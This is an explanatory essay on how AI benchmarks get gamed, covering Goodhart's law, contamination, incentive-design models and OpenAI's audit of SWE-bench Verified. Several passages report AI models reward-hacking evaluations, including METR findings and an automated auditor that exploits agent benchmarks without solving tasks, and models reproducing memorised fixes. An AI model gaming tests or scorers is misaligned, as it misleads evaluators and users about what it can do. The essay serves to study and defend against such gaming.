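# Gaming private AI benchmarks, and whether a test can stay harder to game than to pass honestly

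## What it means to game a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or programming, and most readers take the score as a measure of that ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a widely cited definition with the same two parts, a dataset and a metric. The dataset usually includes an answer key. Because every system is given the same tasks, leaderboards can rank systems by score.

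MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% at the time, compared with roughly 90% for human experts, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Developers put such scores in launch announcements, companies consult them when choosing a model, and journalists use them to describe how fast the field is moving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), lists investment and policy among the decisions that scores now influence. Regulators also depend on benchmarks, and Branford and Kraft cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

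A developer gains from a higher score whether or not the system has improved. Gaming a benchmark means raising the score in ways that do not improve the ability (or, for tests of behaviour, the conduct) that the benchmark is meant to measure, whereas honest improvement raises the score by improving that ability or conduct. Evaluators can defend against gaming in two main ways, by keeping the test items secret and by drawing them from realistic use.

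### From the money supply to exam grades

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, a name from economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation through the money supply. Each bank tended to target the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Goodhart later recalled this as a humorous throwaway line with some limited observation behind it and no deeper analysis, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

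Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the logic with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, less closely, with births a year or so later. These correlations hold only while nobody tries to use them to control the outcome. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

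Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with audit in British universities and drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. One of Strathern's examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. This example is much closer to an AI leaderboard than the money supply is. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the point to benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while performance on it tracks the underlying capability, and that optimising for the benchmark weakens that link.

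In its modern form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it to measure once it becomes a target. The law leaves open how this happens, and whether keeping a benchmark private helps depends a good deal on the mechanism.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It starts with a goal that someone cares about but cannot observe, and a metric that stands in for it.

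In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores selects for both ability and luck. Suppose five models take a 500-question test, and each would answer 90% of such questions correctly in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points, and the best of the five scores will on average be about 1.6 points above that model's true level, even though nobody has cheated. The blogger shash42 describes a less obvious case in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* Benchmark makers sometimes try their questions on a leading model and keep only the ones it gets wrong, say 30% of them, so that the model scores zero at launch. If the mistakes were independent accidents, a new model of the same strength would score 70%. Real mistakes are not independent, as shash42 concedes, but even a partial effect makes scores rise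 faster than ability.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches cases where the old relation between score and ability no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that solve more short programming puzzles may also do better on long software projects. A developer who runs hundreds of training experiments and keeps the model with the highest puzzle score may end up with one unlike any of the models for which this was true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change can come suddenly as selection pressure grows.

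The causal variant needs an intervention, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a teacher. The teacher can alter grades, which changes only the metric, or drill general test-taking skill, which affects every test score and makes the scores a weaker measure of what else students know. For AI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers are often better, because informative answers tend to be long, yet selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. On a benchmark whose judges favour length, padding would likewise raise scores without improving the answers.

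Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. An evaluator wants to know which model is most capable, while a developer wants its model to rank first. Branford and Kraft cite Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, as an example. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer can also use any of the other mechanisms, for instance by submitting many variants so that one scores well by chance.

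Secrecy helps against some of these mechanisms more than others. It does nothing about luck, since hidden questions produce lucky scores just as published ones do, but testing the winner again on fresh questions can correct for that. It does little about extreme selection, except that a developer who sees few scores cannot search very hard. It works partly against causal shortcuts, because a developer cannot train a model on answers it does not have, but can still train it on the format if that is known. Secrecy should help most against adversarial gaming, because an adversary has to know something about a measure to exploit it.

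Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that people cannot game a metric they do not know, but that secrecy "is prone to degrade over time" as participants infer the metric from who gets rewarded. Schools write new exams every year for this reason, and students who know the usual types of question still have an advantage. Manheim is also discussing stronger secrecy than most AI benchmarks have, in which participants do not know what the evaluator measures. AI developers nearly always know the subject, the format and often a few sample items, and lack only the particular questions.

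### Who does the gaming, and how

Both developers and models can game a benchmark. A developer can do so before the test, when it chooses the training data and which version of a model to submit, and afterwards, when it chooses which results to publish. Gaming by the model itself, during the test, matters more than it used to because many benchmarks now give a model a computer, tools and a task that takes many steps, then run a program to check the outcome. A model can sometimes satisfy the checking program without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone at the developer intending it.

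In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far benchmarks can be gamed. They built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for weaknesses in a benchmark's software and then writes a working exploit, using only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task. These results show what a model could do, not what models do unprompted, but the paper also collects reports of real cases. The evaluation organisation METR found that the 2025 models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, but it had obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying existing fixes.

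Hiding the items from the developer gives no protection here, because a model has to see a task to attempt it. Better engineering of the test does help. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, Wang and colleagues cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

The developer's routes differ in how much they depend on the hidden items. Contamination, which depends on them entirely, means that test items or their answers have got into the training data. This can happen by accident, since developers train on text from much of the web and people post test questions there. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents and planted shortcuts, points out. The same paper describes subtler routes, such as training and test samples that share a common source, or repeated queries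 to the same hidden set. Leakage is the wider term for any flow of information about hidden items to the party under test. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model, checks its score and keeps the changes that helped gets information about the test without reading a question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting.

Training on the test task is harder to judge. The developer trains on material of the same kind as the test items, but not on the items themselves. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, choosing training examples that closely resemble the test, with effects similar to memorisation. But a student who works through past papers learns some of the subject as well as how to pass the exam. Whether such training is mostly gaming or mostly honest improvement depends on how narrow the benchmark is.

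Selective reporting requires no knowledge of the test items. A developer can test ten versions of a model and publish only the best result, or run twenty benchmarks and announce only the eight that went well. Keeping the items secret does not prevent this, but requiring developers to publish every result would.

Models that reward-hack exploit the scorer, and developers can do the same. When another AI model grades the answers, training on its feedback can teach a model the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Some benchmarks also have shortcuts in the questions themselves. According to shash42, a system can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test that is supposed to require understanding images, without seeing the images. This shortcut doesn't depend on contamination. Cases like this lead shash42 to conclude that a benchmark measures the simplest way of improving scores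 on it, regardless of the ability it is named for.

### Secret tests and representative tests

"Private" covers several arrangements. With a public benchmark, anyone can read the questions and the answers. Some organisers publish the questions but withhold the answers, which prevents copying from the key but still lets a developer study the questions or pay experts to solve them. A semi-private set consists of unpublished items that the evaluator sends to the developer's servers at every test. This is a common compromise because companies typically run their commercial models on their own machines, but it means the developer can record the items. A fully private set never reaches a machine that the developer controls, so the developer has to hand over the model or accept some arrangement that both sides trust. Many evaluators release some items for practice and hold others back. If a model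 does much better on the released items than on equally hard held-out ones, something other than ability probably explains the gap.

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks to see whether withholding items makes a benchmark last. They looked for saturation, which occurs when the best models' scores are so high and so close together that the test no longer separates them. They found high or very high saturation in 29 benchmarks, and no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on private test sets alone. They may well be right, but they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, which is too few to settle much. Saturation also differs from gaming, because a test can saturate when models honestly master what it covers.

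Representativeness is a separate property. A test item has it if it comes from, or closely resembles, situations a system meets in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says that if a test has the same distribution of tasks as deployment, the tasks themselves would raise a model's evaluation awareness (its suspicion that it is being tested) about equally in both, and the test can still stand in for deployment.

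A test can be secret or relevant to the job without being both. A firm that wants an assistant for fixing bugs could test candidates on a hundred logic puzzles that no outsider has seen, but the results would reveal little about bug-fixing. SWE-bench is relevant to that job but not secret. Its tasks are real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and anyone can look them up.

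Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to game, while representativeness means that some attempts at gaming will probably also make the model more useful, because the developer is training it on tasks that resemble users' work. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which scores AI code-review tools by whether programmers act on their suggestions, relies on both effects. It argues that faking the score would require changing the behaviour of thousands of independent programmers, and that the most sophisticated strategy left, making suggestions that programmers want to follow, is indistinguishable from legitimate improvement.

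### The cost question

The question for any benchmark is then whether gaining, say, five points takes more effort and risk by gaming than by honest improvement. Gaming takes work, such as collecting look-alike problems or testing hundreds of variants. It also carries the risk that someone finds out and the penalty that would follow: a withdrawn result, lost customers, a damaged reputation. Honest improvement takes research, data and computing power, but carries no such risk.

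Detection looks like the weak point. Branford and Kraft think widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove, and accidental contamination could explain many suspicious scores. The comparison between gaming a test and passing it honestly is even simpler for a model in the middle of the test, because it has no customers to lose. Wang and colleagues describe AI agents as converging on the easiest path to a high score, whether that means solving the task or hacking the test.

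Whether a test is harder to game than to pass honestly can change over time, even if the questions stay the same. At launch, few people care about the score, so there is little reason to game it. The reward for a high score grows once buyers and journalists start to use the benchmark. Gaming also tends to get easier as items leak, question types become familiar and someone finds an exploit that others can reuse. Honest improvement can become harder or easier. The last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain, but general progress makes old tests easier. A score that once took a leading laboratory's full effort may take the next generation of models no special effort. Evaluators can make gaming harder again by repairing the checking software or replacing the questions, though this takes work.

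## When honest work is the cheapest way to a high score

Teachers had to compare the effort of cheating with the effort of honest work long before AI evaluators did. A student can raise a grade by learning the material or by cheating, and the teacher sees only the results. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) modeled this mathematically in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* and worked out exactly when an evaluator can make honest work the better option.

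### A student who can study or cheat

The student in the model has a fixed amount of effort to divide among studying, cheating on the test and looking up homework answers online. The teacher can't see how the student divides it and sees only features, in this case a test score and a homework score. A scoring rule turns the features into a grade, and the student wants the highest grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan require little of the rule except that it be monotone, meaning that better features never lower the grade. For a benchmark, the efforts would include research and collecting look-alike problems, the features would be scores on groups of items, and the scoring rule would be the formula for the headline number.

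Suppose an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Cheating or copying raises a single score faster, but if both scores count equally towards the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points to the grade, so the student will cheat. If each extra hour adds as many points as the last, studying raises the grade fastest as long as the test and the homework each count for less than two-thirds of it.

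Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. The student could get the same scores in 40 minutes, by spending 20 minutes cheating on the test and 20 minutes copying homework. No grading scheme will make this student study, because cheating and copying earn the same scores in less time, however much each score counts.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. An evaluator can induce a given kind of effort if and only if no other mix of efforts yields features at least as good with less total effort. (To "induce" an effort is to make it one of the agent's best choices, even if others tie with it.) If the evaluator wants several kinds of effort at once, the same condition must hold for every mixture of them. Whether the evaluator can succeed therefore depends only on the rates at which some kinds of effort can replace others. The size of the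 budget and how fast returns diminish affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

The theorem also implies that if any monotone rule induces the effort, then so does a linear one, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. So an evaluator who has shown that no set of weights works doesn't need to try more complex monotone rules.

Half of the proof is the swap argument. The other half uses duality, a standard result about pairs of optimisation problems. In one problem, the student looks for the cheapest mix of efforts that matches everything an hour of studying produces. In the other, the teacher looks for prices on the features that make an hour of studying worth as much as possible, on condition that no effort earns more than one point an hour. Duality guarantees that the two problems have the same answer. So if the student can't match an hour of studying in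 less than an hour, there are prices at which studying earns one point an hour and nothing else earns more. Those prices are the weights. (With diminishing returns, the teacher has to calculate them at the level of effort the student is supposed to reach.)

Good weights can still be hard to find. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, two different weightings each induce only the efforts the evaluator wants, but their average does not.

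### Public and hidden items

The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark with both public and hidden items. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of real improvement adds 1 point to both the public and hidden scores, while one unit of gaming adds 3 points to the public score and g points to the hidden score. Here g measures how much gaming carries over to items the developer hasn't seen.

Let p be the weight on public items and h the weight on hidden items, with p + h = 1. A unit of improvement earns p + h, and a unit of gaming earns 3p + gh. Improvement wins when

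h × (1 − g) > 2p,

which is the same as h > 2 / (3 − g). If g is 0.2, the hidden items need more than 71% of the weight. If g is 0.6, they need more than 83%. Once g reaches 1, no weighting makes improvement the better choice, because gaming does at least as well on the hidden items and three times as well on the public ones.

Kleinberg and Raghavan, like Manheim, doubt that a secret metric stays secret, and they add that secrecy favours insiders. Hiding only the test items is a more modest step that works by lowering g.

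A second way of gaming can undo this. Suppose a developer also finds a source of information about the hidden items, and a unit of effort spent on it adds 2 points to the hidden score and nothing to the public one. Improvement raises the combined score more than this only if the hidden items have less than half the weight. But with g at 0.2, they need more than 71% to make the first kind of gaming unattractive. No weight meets both conditions, and by the theorem no other monotone formula will help. The developer can match a unit of improvement on both scores with a third of a unit of ordinary gaming and a little under half a unit of leakage, 0.8 units in all. So an evaluator who responds to public gaming by shifting weight to the hidden set also increases the reward for attacking the hidden set.

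Without leakage, putting all the weight on hidden items makes improvement win for any g below 1. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, and a small hidden set gives noisy scores. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of weights as a contract between a benchmark designer and a laboratory that dislikes risk. In its model, the best weight for a single item is xw / (x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the laboratory can improve on it, s is the noise in the score and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. Noisier items get less weight because a laboratory has less reason to pay for real progress when it can't count on that progress showing up in its score.

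### The chance of getting caught

So far, the only drawback to gaming has been the effort it takes. Suppose the evaluator catches a unit of gaming with probability d, cancels its points and deducts a further L points. On average, the unit is then worth (1 − d) times its usual value, minus dL.

With equal weights and g at 0.2, a unit of gaming is worth 1.6 points before any penalty, compared with 1 for improvement. Improvement earns more on average if the detection rate d is greater than 0.6 / (1.6 + L), where L is the penalty beyond losing the gamed points. With no such penalty, the evaluator has to catch more than 37.5% of the gaming. A penalty of 4.4 points lowers that threshold to 10%. A penalty can also deter gaming when no choice of weights would. With g at 1 and equal weights, gaming earns 2 points, but a penalty of 8 points deters it if the detection rate is above 10%.

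A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size relative to the value of a point. If a place on the leaderboard becomes ten times as valuable and the penalty in money stays the same, the 4.4 points shrink to 0.44 and the evaluator needs to catch more than 29%. Something like this may happen in schools. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that unscrupulous teachers may be more likely to cheat as the incentives for high scores increase, for instance by changing students' answer sheets or obtaining the exam in advance. For AI developers, d is probably small because it is hard to prove that contamination was deliberate, so the penalty would have to be severe.

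### When to announce what will be on the test

Police have to decide whether to tell drivers where the speed traps are. Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) uses this decision as a model for exams. A 2004 working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, also presents the idea, with the algebra.

Imagine 10 police officers patrolling 100 miles of road, each able to watch one mile. Speeding is worth $10 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $50. If drivers don't know where the officers are, the expected fine is $5 a mile and everyone speeds. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on those 10 miles. With 30 officers, the expected fine under secrecy rises to $15 a mile, so secrecy stops speeding on all 100 miles, while an announcement would stop it on only 30. Announcing is better when the gain from speeding is larger than the expected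 fine under secrecy but smaller than the full fine.

In an exam, the miles are items of knowledge, the officers are questions, and the gain from speeding is the effort a student saves by not learning an item. In Lazear's example, 10 questions are drawn from 100 items, the effort to learn an item ranges from 0 to 1, and the penalty for missing a question is 0.5. If most items are near the hard end of that range, students learn 2.5 items on average when they know the questions and 0.25 when they don't. If most are near the easy end, they learn 7.5 when they know the questions and 9.75 when they don't. Lazear thinks this explains why young children get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may hear only the general subject area.

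For the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, without saying where it would stop them. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional bursts of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy. AI evaluators use a similar kind of random monitoring when they withhold tasks at random.

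Most AI benchmarks seem closer to Lazear's case for secrecy. Asking a model thousands of questions costs much less than examining a person, and the large developers have the means to improve across a whole subject. Announcing what a test will cover makes more sense when an ability is so hard to build that developers would ignore a vague test of it. A narrow public challenge might then prompt work that otherwise wouldn't happen.

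Lazear's argument for announcing needs a large adjustment for AI, though, because it assumes that students don't cheat and that a student who has learned an announced item really knows it. Someone who learns ten announced spelling words does know them, but an AI model can memorise the answer to a mathematics problem without knowing how to solve it. An AI evaluator who wants the benefits of announcing should therefore publish the topics and keep the questions private.

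Even then, preparation can be specific to one test. Lazear cites research by Daniel Koretz and colleagues on schools that switch to a new test covering the same type of material. Students do worse at first, then improve over time. If they go back to the old test, they do worse on it than they did before the switch. At least part of the original score seems to have come from preparing for that particular test.

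Uncertainty about a test can also distort what developers work on. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who are unsure how the evaluator weighs each feature. Such people favour features whose weight they expect to be high and are fairly certain of, which may not be the ones the evaluator wants them to improve. A developer that doesn't know what a hidden set covers might likewise spend most of its money on the topics in the sample questions.

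### Why no proxy is perfect

Kleinberg and Raghavan require only that an agent's best choice be an honest one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study a stricter condition, that a proxy reward never increases when the true reward, which represents what the designer cares about, decreases. They call the pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy, or way of behaving, to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

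Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no plan can score higher than another on the proxy and be worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second plan.

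The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and every small change to that policy's action probabilities. Then a proxy can be unhackable only if the proxy and the true reward rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Excluding bad policies doesn't avoid this result, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose reward is within some fixed margin of the best.

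This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums use weights that really differ, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other. This argument fails when the list of policies is finite, because the slightly changed policy may not be on it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward.

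The negative result seems to be the relevant one for benchmarks, because a developer can adjust a model in countless small ways. But it concerns whether a harmful swap exists and leaves open whether anyone would find it worthwhile. In the earlier benchmark, with 80% of the weight on hidden items and g at 0.2, a unit of improvement earns 1 point and a unit of gaming earns 0.76. A developer that puts two units into gaming gets 1.52 points and beats a developer that puts only one unit into improvement. The benchmark is hackable because the less able model scores higher. Yet a developer with two units available gets the most points by putting both into improvement.

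Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense. But this definition misses some gaming of benchmarks. If a developer spends its whole budget on gaming and its model ends up no worse than last year's, the benchmark doesn't count as hacked, even though the score is misleading.

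Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, are more pessimistic about effort itself. They assume that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation measures, that resources are limited and that the AI system responds to the evaluation. They conclude that the system will systematically neglect the unmeasured dimensions. They expect the problem to get worse for agents with many tools, because the number of tool pairs that can interact grows much faster than the number of tools (10 tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190). But in their model each kind of effort improves only one dimension, whereas studying beats cheating in the classroom example because it improves two scores at once. If work on general ability also improves skills that the benchmark doesn't cover, their proof no longer applies, although some neglect may remain.

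### Unknown costs, leaks and rivals

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features. AI evaluators usually don't. If g is 0.2 and a unit of gaming adds 5 points to the public score instead of the 3 the evaluator expected, the hidden items need over 83% of the weight instead of 71%. An evaluator who had chosen 75% to leave a margin would reward gaming more than honest work.

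Haupt and colleagues estimated the cost of improving on nearly 15,000 benchmark items, using a family of small language models that had received different amounts of each type of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest method for about half of the items, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about a third, and more pretraining on general text for only 14%. Items for which pretraining was cheapest cost a median of 29 times as much to improve on as those for which fine-tuning was cheapest. A benchmark that counts every item equally therefore tends to push laboratories towards fine-tuning. The estimates are rough, though, and one item about dog tricks could plausibly rank anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd. They also don't separate gaming from honest improvement, because a laboratory can fine-tune a model for either purpose.

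*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures more directly how hard a benchmark is to game. It treats a benchmark made up of many datasets as an election in which the datasets vote on the models, and calculates the minimum number of datasets a developer would have to train on to come first. No efficient method can find this minimum in the worst case, but the paper can compute it exactly for any particular benchmark. Evaluators can use the number to compare benchmark designs, although it counts datasets rather than money, and a developer can't train directly on a dataset it has never seen.

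The model also assumes that the link between effort and score is fixed. On a real benchmark, g rises as items leak, and a hidden weight of 75% is safe when g is 0.2 but not when it is 0.6. Time can also favour honest work. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) studies repeated evaluations in which the effects of some effort carry over to later rounds. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) summarises the result as showing that an evaluator can induce a greater range of good behaviour when improvement carries over and gaming does not.

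Replacing the questions between rounds creates roughly that situation. If improvement counts in two rounds and gaming in only one, the hidden weight needed at g = 0.2 falls from 71% to 36%. But some gaming lasts too, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring software. Repetition may also fail to help when gaming takes extremely little effort. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which models evaluation as a ladder with promotion and relegation, finds that even the best design can then provide no incentive to improve.

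The assumption of a single agent is perhaps the least realistic for AI, because many developers take the same test. Suppose that one developer's gaming adds 3 points to the public score and 0.2 to the hidden score, while a rival with inside information can add 0.2 to the public score and 3 to the hidden score. The first developer stays honest only if the hidden score has more than 71% of the weight, and the rival only if the public score does, so no weighted average works for both. Using the lower of the two scores would work, because a unit of gaming raises it by 0.2 for either developer, while a unit of improvement raises it by 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that simple weights are enough therefore doesn't carry over to a mixed group. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard it is to compute a good rule for many agents.

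Real developers also compete for customers and funding. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers, funders, a regulator and the media. They compared public benchmarks with private ones, which hid both the test items and the weight given to each ability. Making a benchmark private narrowed the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied users in most cases, but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its scoring and consumer needs are partly set by hand. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since developers who work honestly towards a hidden test will improve at whatever it rewards, and users gain little if it rewards things they don't need.

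## SWE-bench: moving from public problems to private code

When a programmer fixes a bug in an open-source project, the bug report, the fix and its tests usually stay in the project's public history. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses that history to build a benchmark from 2,294 reports of real problems in 12 Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches changes that break something else. A model gets credit only if every test passes.

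In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Launch announcements soon routinely included scores on it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the cause was the models or the test, OpenAI took the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 turned out to have serious flaws in their tests or description.

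Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool support Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests were too broad. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three in the same change.

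The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model tended to fail and where broken tests are most likely to turn up. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 were flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

A model can pass a test like the one for get_annotation if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not explicitly requested in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it.

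OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every problem in the set. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to get details from each model. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced most of the description and the fix.

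OpenAI didn't say how many problems were affected or how many points the exposure added, but a later score gives some idea. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 or so that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Better guesses about what other programmers would do may explain some of those passes, but memory of the original fixes is the most obvious explanation.

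OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Contamination required no effort from developers, who had to work to avoid it.

### Three sets with different protection

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

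The public set has 731 problems from 11 open-source projects under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. Scale AI argues in its *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement that the legal complications will lead developers to leave such code out of their training data. The licences can only discourage contamination, because anyone can still download the code. When OpenAI probed models for memorised answers on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The licences may have helped, but the length of the fixes may also have contributed, since a 107-line fix is harder to reproduce from memory than a two-line one.

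Scale keeps a held-out set of 858 problems from 12 other copyleft projects to detect whether developers have trained on the public problems. It doesn't publish scores on this set on its leaderboards.

The commercial set has 276 problems from the private code of 18 startups. Scale publishes the scores but not the code. Because the code was never on the public web, this set should prevent contamination that the licences can't. It is still only semi-private, because model developers' servers receive the code during tests. A developer could also buy code from similar startups to train on. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same people, that used problems like these for training. But much of the gain from such training would probably be honest improvement.

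### How far scores fall on private code

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task and tools and collects its answer, so the table includes only models that Scale tested on both sets with the same harness. The 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. The matching commercial scores come from Morph, a company that sells coding tools and copied Scale's commercial leaderboard in September 2026. The 2025 scores come from Deng and colleagues, who limited each attempt to 50 turns and $2.

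| Model | Harness | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | mini-swe-agent, 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | mini-swe-agent, 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | mini-swe-agent, 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-swe-agent, 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | SWE-Agent, 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
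| GPT-5 (medium) | SWE-Agent, 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-Agent, 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-Agent, 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Agent, 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | SWE-Agent, 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model does worse on the private code. The 2026 models drop by about 10 points on average, and only Claude Opus 4.6's drop is small enough to be chance, given Scale's margins of error.

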